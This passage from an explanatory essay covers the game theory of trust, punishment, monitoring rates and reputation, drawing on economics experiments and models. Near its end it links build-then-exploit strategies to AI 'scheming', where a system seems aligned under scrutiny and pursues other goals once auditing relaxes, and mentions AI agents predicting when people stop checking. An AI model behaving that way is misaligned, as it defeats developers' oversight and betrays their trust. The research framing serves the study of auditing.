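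Other variants forgive according to a rule. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Axelrod calculated that it would have won his first tournament, but it finished 24th in the second, partly because other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. Borufsen's program had rules for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it also checked whether its partner seemed to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, and if so it stopped cooperating. Knight and colleagues suggest that these precautions brought little benefit among Axelrod's mostly cooperative entries.

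In the trust game, a trustor who has been let down can be lenient by refusing to trust for a limited time. If she refuses for one year, honesty is worthwhile for the trustee when w is at least 0.67. That threshold falls to 0.46 if she refuses for two years and to 0.4 if she refuses permanently. A farmer with a settled neighbour can therefore use a short punishment, which wastes less cooperation if the neighbour just got the day wrong.

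### Repetition is no guarantee

If the trustor always refuses and her neighbour would always cheat, neither gains by changing alone, however long they expect to live side by side. Tewolde and colleagues describe a general theorem that repetition can sustain any outcome better for every player than an equilibrium of the single game, provided another round is likely enough. But the single-game equilibrium is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, and the theorem doesn't predict which outcome people will reach.

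Experiments suggest that players often fail to cooperate even when lasting cooperation is possible. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had students play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a 75% chance of another round (w = 0.75). In one version the payoffs were T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, so cooperation required w to be at least 0.67. In the other, T was 4 and R was 2, which lowered the requirement to 0.5. Although w met the requirement in both versions, players cooperated in only 21% of moves in the first and 43% in the second. Exceeding the threshold by a wider margin seems to help, though the stakes were also higher in the second version.

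### Retaliation in groups

Refusing to cooperate with a cheat is harder when he belongs to a group. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared project. In a common version, four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed pays each player 0.4 tokens. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

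Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. One of the three then stops contributing in order to punish him:

| | Free rider | Player who retaliates | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Free rider contributes nothing | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| One player stops in retaliation | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

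Her retaliation costs the free rider and each innocent player 8 tokens, and it leaves the innocent players worse off than if nobody had contributed. The innocent players can't easily tell whether she is punishing someone or free riding herself, and they have good reason to stop contributing too. In a survey of 12 such experiments, players contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens at first, but by the last round 73% contributed nothing.

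### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish individuals. They ran the game above with 112 students in Zurich, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After seeing each group member's contribution, players could assign one another up to ten punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two points cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

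Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds and others changed groups every round. Nobody could build up a reputation, because the computer hid who was who from one round to the next. Selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round, and by the usual backward reasoning they would never punish or contribute at all. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

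| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players mostly punished people who contributed less than the others, and punished them more heavily the less they gave. In the fixed groups, 89% of those punished for contributing less than everything gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

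Higher contributions did not immediately make the groups richer, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, but groups with changing members did so only in the last two rounds.

This suggested that punishment might pay off in a longer game, and Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested the idea in 2008. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else. In the 10-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more than those who couldn't, but earned 4.7 fewer per round. In the 50-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more per round. Players who knew they had 50 rounds also contributed more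 and punished less harshly from the start. Earnings fell sharply in the final round, when players had no future earnings to protect.

### Who pays for the punishment

Someone still has to do the punishing. In the four-player example, the free rider earns 44 tokens but would have earned 32 by contributing. Three punishment points cut his earnings to 30.8, making free riding less profitable than contributing. One player can assign all three points for 4 tokens, or the three contributors can assign one each for a total of 3 tokens. If he then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other three gains 8 tokens. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two gains the same 8 tokens but pays nothing. Someone who cooperates but leaves others to pay for punishing cheats is a second-order free rider.

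If everyone leaves punishment to others, nobody punishes and the free rider carries on. Punishing these second-order free riders runs into the same problem, because somebody has to bear the burden of that too.

One proposed answer is that some people punish out of anger, without working out whether they will gain from it. In the working-paper version of their study, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and that these emotions were stronger the further the free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. They took this as support for the idea that emotions make threats believable. Anger would also explain why students punished people they would probably never meet again. In a related model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, even a minority of players who care about fairness can keep a whole group contributing, as long as they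 can punish.

Anger doesn't explain why people who punish at a loss to themselves haven't lost out over time to people who don't punish. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and colleagues argued in 2003 that once free riders are rare, punishers seldom have to act, so they are only slightly worse off than other cooperators. The success of groups with many punishers could then make up for that small disadvantage. This explanation depends on punishment benefiting the group, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

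Groups can also reward people who punish, or divide the work of punishing in advance. Neighbours who hear about a cheat can refuse to deal with him, and may lose very little by doing so.

### Feuds and punished cooperators

Dreber and colleagues also ran both versions of their Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of moves in one version and from 43% to 60% in the other, but average earnings did not change significantly. The players who earned most rarely punished and usually answered a defection by defecting, as tit-for-tat does, while those who earned least tended to punish.

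That is good evidence against costly punishment between two people, since refusing to cooperate penalizes the uncooperative partner and costs less. It is weaker evidence about groups, where refusing to cooperate harms everyone. The link between punishing and low earnings is also only a correlation, although Dreber and colleagues tried to rule out that punishers had just met worse partners.

Punishers can also provoke revenge. Gächter and two co-authors ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they did about as heavily as they punished free riders. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In five cities, allowing punishment did not significantly raise contributions.

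Players punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, presumably because they suspected cooperators of having punished them. Punishing cooperators was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students can't establish which causes which, but it does show that the Zurich results depended partly on where the experiment took place, since most earlier studies came from cities where people seldom punished cooperators.

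In most of these experiments, a punished player could not tell who had punished him. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, removed that protection for some of the 120 students in their study, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In one version, players could punish once per round and stayed anonymous. In another, everyone saw who had punished whom and could respond, and the round continued until the punishing stopped. Average earnings per round in the second half of the game were:

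- 22.7 tokens without punishment
- 27.7 with anonymous punishment
- 24.3 when players could take revenge

Contributions were similar in the two versions with punishment, but feuds used up most of the gain when players could take revenge. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 27.7 and 24.3 was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that the long-run benefit of punishment is much less certain when people know who punished them, as they usually do in a village or an office.

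Punishment can also enforce a bad rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports on a version of the game in which contributing wasted money, and players still used punishment to enforce contributions.

One of the largest experiments on punishment helps explain why the results vary so much. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of rules, half of which allowed punishment. The rules varied in group size, number of rounds, the price of punishment and eleven other features. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered groups' earnings by 11% on the main measure and by about half as much in a follow-up. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss under some rules to a 43% gain under others. Chance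 accounts for a good part of that spread, but not all of it.

Whether players could talk mattered more than three times as much as any other factor. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk, and the price and strength of punishment hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and who will punish, which would reduce revenge and second-order free riding, but their experiment didn't test this directly. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the follow-up results, and none of them did as well as a fairly simple statistical model. Someone who is sure that punishment will help a particular group is therefore probably overconfident.

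### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, usually had graduated sanctions. Penalties were small for a first or minor offence and larger for serious or repeated ones.

In the earlier example of the farmers' mix-ups, a neighbour who fails to turn up once is almost as likely to be honest as to be a cheat. If each year's mix-ups are independent, the chance that he is a cheat rises to 92% after two failures in a row and 99% after three. So the village can start with a small fine, which does little harm to an honest person, and save expulsion for people who are almost certainly cheats. A light penalty may also give an honest person less reason to seek revenge.

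Some of these communities also addressed second-order free riding by making punishment someone's job and rewarding them for doing it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows on the common pasture kept half the money. In some Japanese villages, the guards who patrolled shared land could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught breaking the rules.

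Ostrom's cases can't show how much graduated sanctions contributed to the communities' success, because the same communities also tended to make their own rules, watch each other and settle disputes cheaply. Their members could also talk to each other, which laboratory evidence suggests is important. Harsher penalties also backed up the mild ones. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups of four played for 40 rounds, and players who could only express disapproval of free riders sustained cooperation less well than players who could fine them.

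## How much checking cooperation needs

Retaliation works only if someone notices the abuse, and much abuse stays hidden until someone makes the effort to look for it. Perret and colleagues give the example of an online buyer who can't easily tell whether the goods she received are genuine. Other customers' reviews only partly help, because working out which are genuine also takes time.

Suppose the neighbour does turn up at harvest, but stacks the trustor's sheaves so carelessly that much of the grain rots over the winter. She might blame the damp. To find out, she would have to spend part of a day pulling the stacks apart. Let c be the payoff she loses by making one check, and m the share of harvests she checks. If careless work benefits him and harms her as much as his staying at home would, the payoffs are the same as before.

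### The lowest rate that deters a cheat

As before, cheating gains the neighbour 4 units now (T − R) and costs him 6 (R − P) in every later year if the trustor finds out and refuses to deal with him again. When w is 0.9 they can expect nine more years, so he stands to lose 54 units. He loses them only if she happens to check this year, which makes his expected loss 54m. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if 54m is at least 4, so she has to check about 7% of harvests. In general,

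m ≥ (T − R)(1 − w)/((R − P)w)

| Chance of another harvest (w) | Expected later harvests | What he stands to lose | Lowest m that deters him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 54 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 114 | 3.5% |

These rates are low when the future is long enough. At w = 0.9, she checks one harvest in 14 and expects to make less than one check over the whole relationship. If each check lowers her payoff by 1 unit, checking lowers it by an average of 0.07 a year and protects a deal that earns her 6 more than refusing. The same rate deters a neighbour who plans to cheat every year until she finds out, because he faces the same choice each year. Below w = 0.4, even checking every harvest doesn't deter cheating.

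The formula assumes that he knows roughly how often she checks but can't predict when. It also assumes that her checks catch all careless work and that she refuses him permanently once she catches him. If a check misses half of all careless work, she has to check twice as often, or about 15% of harvests at w = 0.9. The length of the refusal matters more. If her checks miss nothing but she refuses him for only one year before starting afresh, she has to check 74% of harvests. Refusing for two years brings that down to 39%.

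A checking rate that deters a calculating neighbour is also poor at catching one who cheats regardless. At w = 0.9 and m = 7%, a neighbour who is careless every year has a 44% chance of being found out before their dealings end. On average he spoils six harvests, which leaves her 24 units worse off than if she had refused him from the start. If she checked a quarter of harvests, he would spoil about three. How much she should check therefore depends on whether she mainly wants to deter a calculating neighbour or identify one who cheats regardless.

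If her checks keep him honest, they find nothing, so she could save money by quietly stopping. But if he expects her to stop, the checks no longer deter him. She can get around this by fixing the rate in advance, for instance by rolling a die after each harvest, or by paying someone else to check. Some remaining doubt about him also gives her a reason to keep checking. At w = 0.9, discovering that a neighbour cheats every year saves her 4 units in each of nine expected later years, or 36 in total. If she would otherwise never check, a check that costs 1 unit is worth making whenever she thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that he cheats every year.

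### A strategy that learns to check less

One obvious compromise is to check a new partner every time and an established one only now and then. Han, Perret and Powers (2021), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a strategy of this kind in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Perret and colleagues later extended the model to other games. Both papers write ε for the cost of a check and p for the probability of making one, which are c and m here. Members of a population follow one of five strategies:

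- **Always Cooperate** never checks.
- **Always Defect** never checks either.
- **Tit-for-tat** has to pay c in every round to find out which move to copy.
- **Trust-based cooperation** is the strategy of the trusting player described earlier. She plays tit-for-tat until her partner reaches the required margin of cooperative moves, called the trust threshold, and returns to it for good if an occasional check (with probability m) reveals a defection.
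- **Trust-based defection** cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then defects in every round. This is a build-then-exploit strategy, designed to take advantage of trust-based cooperation.

In the standard version, 100 members play one another for an average of 50 rounds (w = 0.98). The threshold is 3, m is 25% and c is a quarter of the payoff for mutual cooperation. Members then tend to copy whoever has earned more, under the imitation rule described earlier.

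The payoff formulas make it possible to see what trusting saves and what it risks. With the payoffs used in the 2021 paper (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1), two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each over 50 rounds, because checking costs each of them 12.5. The totals for the two trust-based strategies depend on how often the trusting player keeps checking:

| Total over 50 rounds | m = 25% | m = 4% |
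|---|---|---|
| Trusting player with another trusting player | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| Trusting player with a build-then-exploit player | −12.5 | −25.5 |
| Build-then-exploit player with a trusting player | 10.3 | 44.9 |
| Build-then-exploit player with another of the same kind | 2.3 | 2.3 |

At a checking rate of 25%, two trusting players make about 15 checks each instead of 50. An exploiter goes undetected for four rounds on average and earns far less than he would have by continuing to cooperate. Cutting the rate to 4% saves two trusting players only 2.5 units each, but it lets an exploiter earn nearly 35 more. In a population of only these two strategies, trusting players would earn more on average than exploiters if they made up at least 29% of it at the 25% rate, or at least 88% at the 4% rate.

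Most of the −12.5 comes after the trusting player discovers the cheat. She loses 4 units in the four rounds of exploitation, then nearly 11 more by checking a partner she no longer cooperates with, since tit-for-tat requires a check in every round. If she could walk away instead, as a trustor in the trust game can, she would finish with −1.75. So exploitation probably hurts people who are free to leave less than it hurts the player in this model.

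### When the trusting strategy succeeds

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when c, the payoff a player gives up to make a check, was between zero and about 0.3, or 30% of what a player gains from mutual cooperation. As c rose, tit-for-tat was the first strategy to become rare, and when c was very high, most of the population defected. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the other three raised overall cooperation at every value of c they examined, even though one of the two was designed to cheat.

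They then varied how often the trusting player checks. If checking doesn't reduce her payoff, she does best by checking every time. Otherwise, her strategy is most common at an intermediate rate of checking, since frequent checks take too much from her payoff and rare checks invite exploitation. When trusting players checked very rarely, the strategy that replaced them depended on how much each check reduced the payoff. Tit-for-tat took over if the reduction was small, build-then-exploit if it was moderate, and constant defection if it was large. When the reduction was small and players were very trusting, the trust-based strategies lowered cooperation, because the trusting players sustained the exploiters.

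When Han and colleagues multiplied the game's payoffs by 1,000 and cut the expected length to 20 rounds, build-then-exploit was by far the most common strategy. In longer relationships, trust-based cooperation survived even at high stakes. But the trusting players in this model checked only a quarter of the time, even when a check cost almost nothing compared with the sums involved. Real buyers can check more when more is at stake, so this result is best read as a reason not to check at the same rate whatever the stakes.

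Perret and colleagues compared three games. In addition to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they used the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games. How much it added to cooperation depended on the temptation to defect:

| Game | Who cooperates when checking is costly | Effect of adding trust-based strategies, without errors |
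|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mostly trusting players | Clearly more cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Trusting players and unconditional cooperators | Small |
| Stag Hunt | Trusting players and unconditional cooperators | Little or none |

In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so checks have little to deter. Perret and colleagues found that strategies which respond to the partner's behaviour help cooperation get started in this game. Players who always cooperate can then take over, and they lose no payoff to checking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperators hardly survive, so cooperation depends on players who check at least sometimes.

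Trust is more useful when players make mistakes. A trusting player who checks a quarter of the time misses three quarters of her partner's slips, so most of them don't set off the alternating retaliation that tit-for-tat players fall into. A tit-for-tat player who deliberately forgave that many defections would be easy to exploit, because a partner who always cheated would earn more than an honest one. The trusting player avoids this because she stops being lenient the first time she catches a defection.

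A partner who has little to gain from cheating needs little checking. Perret and colleagues found that trust-based strategies improved cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of moves. They also improved cooperation in the Stag Hunt when there were errors. The benefit lasted until error rates reached about 10%, although trusting players became less common and constant defectors more common as errors increased. Lowering m from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

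Perret and colleagues name several limits of their model. The threshold and the checking rate are fixed, so trusting players can't become more careful when exploiters are common. Players who lose trust also never regain it, and with a 2% error rate and m = 25%, a trusting player has roughly a one in five chance of catching an honest slip within 50 rounds. Letting players rebuild trust could preserve much more cooperation, though it would also give exploiters another chance. Everyone in the model also meets everyone else and finds checking equally easy. Perret and colleagues suggest that AI agents, for example, might be able to check more easily than people, or predict when a person will stop checking.

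Some evidence from people fits the model. Perret and colleagues cite a repeated trust game in which players had to pay to learn what their partner had done. Players checked less when checking cost more, and less in later rounds.

### Partners who are waiting

A build-then-exploit partner is hard to deal with because his good record is genuine. Suppose 70% of neighbours are honest, 20% always cheat, and 10% will cheat once the trustor stops checking. If she checks one harvest and it turns out well, she can rule out the constant cheats, and the chance that her neighbour is honest rises to 87.5%. Ten more good harvests don't raise it if those waiting to cheat are prepared to wait that long.

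She can make him wait longer. If w is 0.9, a relationship has a 73% chance of lasting beyond three harvests but only a 35% chance of lasting beyond ten. An exploiter who has to behave well for ten harvests will often never get to cheat, and in the meantime he is as productive a partner as anyone. But she also has to check every honest neighbour who stays that long seven more times. Perret and colleagues expect that cleverer exploiters would lead trusting players to use longer trial periods and to check more often afterwards.

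Keeping him uncertain is cheaper. Han and colleagues point out that their exploiter knows exactly when the trusting player stops checking every round, which is the worst case for her. In practice he might have to spend time or money finding out, and she has good reason not to tell him. (She does want him to know that she will keep checking occasionally. It is the timing that should stay private.)

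Neither precaution works well if the exploiter is waiting for one unusually large deal. At w = 0.9, the neighbour's future deals with her are worth 54 units to him. If one year she entrusts him with something he could gain 60 units by stealing, even a certain check afterwards won't deter him. His years of honesty over small sums are weak evidence that he would be honest about this one, so she would have to split the deal into smaller parts, get some security beforehand, or screen him again as if he were new.

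Perret and colleagues link the strategy to the AI safety concern about "scheming", in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different ones once they stop watching it closely. In their model, c would be the cost of auditing the system. They suggest extending the model to study which auditing regimes leave developers least exposed to scheming, but they haven't yet fitted it to data from real systems.

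### When everybody stops checking

The same pattern can affect a whole market. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI product and developers who decide whether to make it safe. Safety costs the developer 0.5 a round, while a user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users check less often after three safe rounds. Others give up on a product after three unsafe rounds and rarely check it again.

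With a penalty for unsafe products of only 0.1, the outcome depended on what a check cost:

- When checks were cheap, developers soon all made safe products.
- When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking because products were safe, developers then cut corners, and users became vigilant again.
- When a check cost 1, most users adopted the product without checking at first. Developers took advantage of this, and adoption collapsed.

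A check that costs 1 still costs only a quarter of what a safe product is worth to a user. But a user who stops checking saves the whole cost, while the resulting change in developers' behaviour mostly affects other users. Users who leave the checking to others are much like second-order free riders.

If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, universal adoption of safe products becomes stable, and users no longer have to check. This doesn't show that penalties can replace checks, because in the model the penalty falls on a developer whenever someone uses its unsafe product, even if that user never checks. A regulator must therefore already know which products are unsafe, and the model leaves out the cost of finding out. Bashir and colleagues recommend both meaningful penalties and cheap monitoring.

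### Six AI models in an escape room

All of these results come from strategies that researchers wrote in advance. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much AI models choose to check their teammates.

Four agents play a series of games in which they escape if one of them submits the correct four-part password. Each agent knows one part, which is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent has three options:

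- It can pass.
- It can spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password. A correct one frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, so paying to check lowers it. Trusting a wrong answer or waiting can be fatal.

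Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it gave a wrong answer. Nobody told the other agents when this happened, so they had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer.

Some models check a lot whoever they are playing with, so counting checks alone wouldn't distinguish caution from distrust. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If the model checked less than this baseline, the reduction counted as trust.

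| Checks per game | Memoryless baseline | Partner always reliable | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models reduced their checking by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking less, and Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

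Chen interprets the reductions in checking as trust in a partner who has proved reliable. This fits Claude Opus well, because about a quarter of its baseline checks were on the scripted agent, and those fell along with the rest. It fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less well. Only 7% and 3% of their baseline checks, respectively, were on the scripted agent, so nearly all of the reduction must have been in checks on the other teammates, which were copies of the same model. These two models may have learned that the whole team was reliable, or that the game usually went smoothly.

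The models also reacted differently to failure. After the scripted agent gave one wrong answer in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at it and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28%. The two Claude models spread their checks across the team much as before, including teammates that had never been wrong. The early failure did not change Claude Sonnet's total number of checks. When the scripted agent was reliable for three games and then failed twice, both Claude models checked more than they did with a partner that never failed. Opus made 2.5 checks a game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet made 2.9 instead of 2.2.

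Two failures in a row caused more lasting suspicion than two failures further apart. When the scripted agent was wrong in the first two games, Sonnet directed 57% of its later checks at that agent, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The timing barely changed how much these models checked in total, only whom they suspected. A cluster of errors can reasonably suggest a lasting fault rather than isolated accidents. But the clustered failures were also older, and the agent had been correct in nine games since.

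Models differed in whether an earlier good record softened their reaction to a failure. By the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed after three good games, and 55% at one that had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 92% for the partner that failed later and 82% for the one that failed at the start. It acted more as if failing after a good record were worse than failing at the start, which would be the safer response to a partner that builds trust and then exploits it.

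GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. In the conditions with failures, Flash checked 5.6 times a game, three times as often as GPT-5.1, and volunteered about half as often. 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody had volunteered, and 1% because an agent trusted a wrong password.

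This is good evidence that constant checking can be a bad policy when delay is harmful, though the game's rules partly produce that result. An agent can't check and volunteer in the same round, and someone dies in any round without a volunteer. Most deaths among the other models had the same cause. Learning to trust also wasn't necessary for a good score. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.4 coins, about the same as Opus and more than Sonnet, although it had reduced its checking much less. It had checked little from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner (3.8 coins each) but fell to 1.9 when the partner failed twice in a row, so the best amount of checking depended on how reliable the partner was.

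The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failure. Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive only, and the findings apply to six particular releases that newer models have since replaced. More fundamentally, the scripted agent wasn't exploiting anyone. It gained nothing from its wrong answers and would have given them at the same points however closely the others watched, so checking could reveal errors but not deter them. The experiment shows that some AI models relax around a reliable partner, as partners do in trust-based cooperation, but it didn't test how those models would fare against a partner that was waiting for them to relax.

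### Checks that offend

The discussion so far has counted only the time or money spent on a check. The earlier argument that suspicion breeds opportunism implies that people may also work less hard when they feel distrusted. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in an experiment. One participant, the agent, decided how much work to do for another, the principal. In the version that Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, the agent started with 120 units, and the principal received two units for every one the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free.

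Kosfeld and Falk found that most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum than when they were free to choose. Most of these agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. If all agents were selfish, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when required, so a principal who cared only about money should always require one. When agents differ, the principal gains from those who would otherwise have given almost nothing and loses from those who would have been generous, so the net effect depends on how many there are of each.

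The reaction seems to be real, but its size is doubtful. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer reported that they could not replicate the result for a medium-sized minimum. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 participants. They again found that control made some agents give less, but usually not enough to cancel out the principal's gain from it. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, classes the outcome as mixed.

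Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces, and these answers did resemble those in the original study. In a further experiment, 228 people played the game for a flat fee, so their choices did not affect anyone's earnings, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore express more resentment of control than they act on when money is at stake, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which employees say that monitoring demotivates them.

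A minimum requirement also differs from a check. It limits what the agent can do and shows him in advance that the principal expects little of him. An occasional inspection leaves him free and may show that he has done well. The experiments are evidence about checking only to the extent that people see checks, like minimum requirements, as signs of distrust. A check that everyone faces at random is probably less insulting than one aimed at a particular person.

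Even a mild reaction to being checked could hurt the trustor more than the checking itself. At w = 0.9, the checks that keep her neighbour honest use up about 0.07 units a year. If he resents them and his help becomes 5% less valuable, she loses another 0.5 units, about seven times as much. Checking would still be worthwhile if he would otherwise have cheated her, but not if he was honest all along.

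## Reputation and the treatment of newcomers

A neighbour who finds a new partner every year can cheat each of them once and never face retaliation. Reports of his cheating can stop him, because strangers who hear them can refuse to deal with him. Refusing is in their interest, since a trustor gets 4 by turning away a known cheat and 0 by helping him. Passing on a report takes some effort and mostly benefits other people, so second-order free riders may not bother.

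Let q be the chance that a new partner knows the neighbour's record, and let w now be the chance that he will deal again with anyone at all. If he is always honest, he earns 10 a year. If he always cheats, he earns 14 from a partner who hasn't heard about him and 4 from one who has. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

qw ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When w is 0.9, q has to be at least 0.44. When q is 1, the condition is the same as for two people who keep meeting, so news that reaches everybody deters him as much as repeated dealings with the same person would. The formula assumes that q stays the same however often he cheats. If each victim spreads the news further, a smaller q is enough.

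### Image scoring

Biologists call this mechanism, in which people help those who have helped others, indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave the best-known early model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Players meet in random pairs, and one of them can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a minimum score, and the player helps anyone whose image score is at least that high.

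In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 interactions each per generation, and recipients of help gained ten times what helpers gave up. After 166 generations, every player's rule was to help anyone with a reputation score of zero or higher, including players with no record.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out a simpler version in which a score is either good or bad and depends only on the player's last action. Cooperation can then last only if q is greater than c/b. A farmer's day of work costs 4 and is worth 10 to a neighbour, so the farmers would need to know the records of more than 40% of the people they meet. They would also need to play more than 2.3 rounds on average if they know every record, and more than nine if they know half. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports almost the same condition for agents that learn as they play, γq > c/b, where γ is the weight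 they give to future payoffs. With the farmers' numbers, this is the formula above in different notation.

The larger the group, the harder it is to know enough members' records. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

A player who knows nothing about a partner still has to treat him as good or bad. Nowak and Sigmund report that wherever indirect reciprocity works, players who presume that unknown partners are good outcompete more suspicious ones. This supports default trust, but players in their model cannot escape a bad score by changing names.

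A more basic fault of image scoring is that it treats refusing to help a cheat the same as cheating. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because he cheated someone last year. Carl sees only that Ann refused somebody, so he refuses her, and Dora then refuses Carl. Ann, Carl and Dora now all have worse reputations, though none of them cheated. Ann could have protected her score by helping Bob, and a selfish player in her position often would.

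### Standing

Ann's refusal looks different to an onlooker who knows about Bob. Rules that take the partner's reputation into account can treat it as justified:

| What a player does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

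*A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors, while a standing rule can. But the standing rule requires onlookers to have more information, because they have to know whom a player refused to help and what that person had done.

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later examined 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging in the helping game. Only eight, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted every rival way of acting. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) compares 1,048,576 combinations across Prisoner's Dilemmas, Snowdrift games and Stag Hunts. With error rates of 2%, a group of 1,024 stood out as cooperative and very stable.

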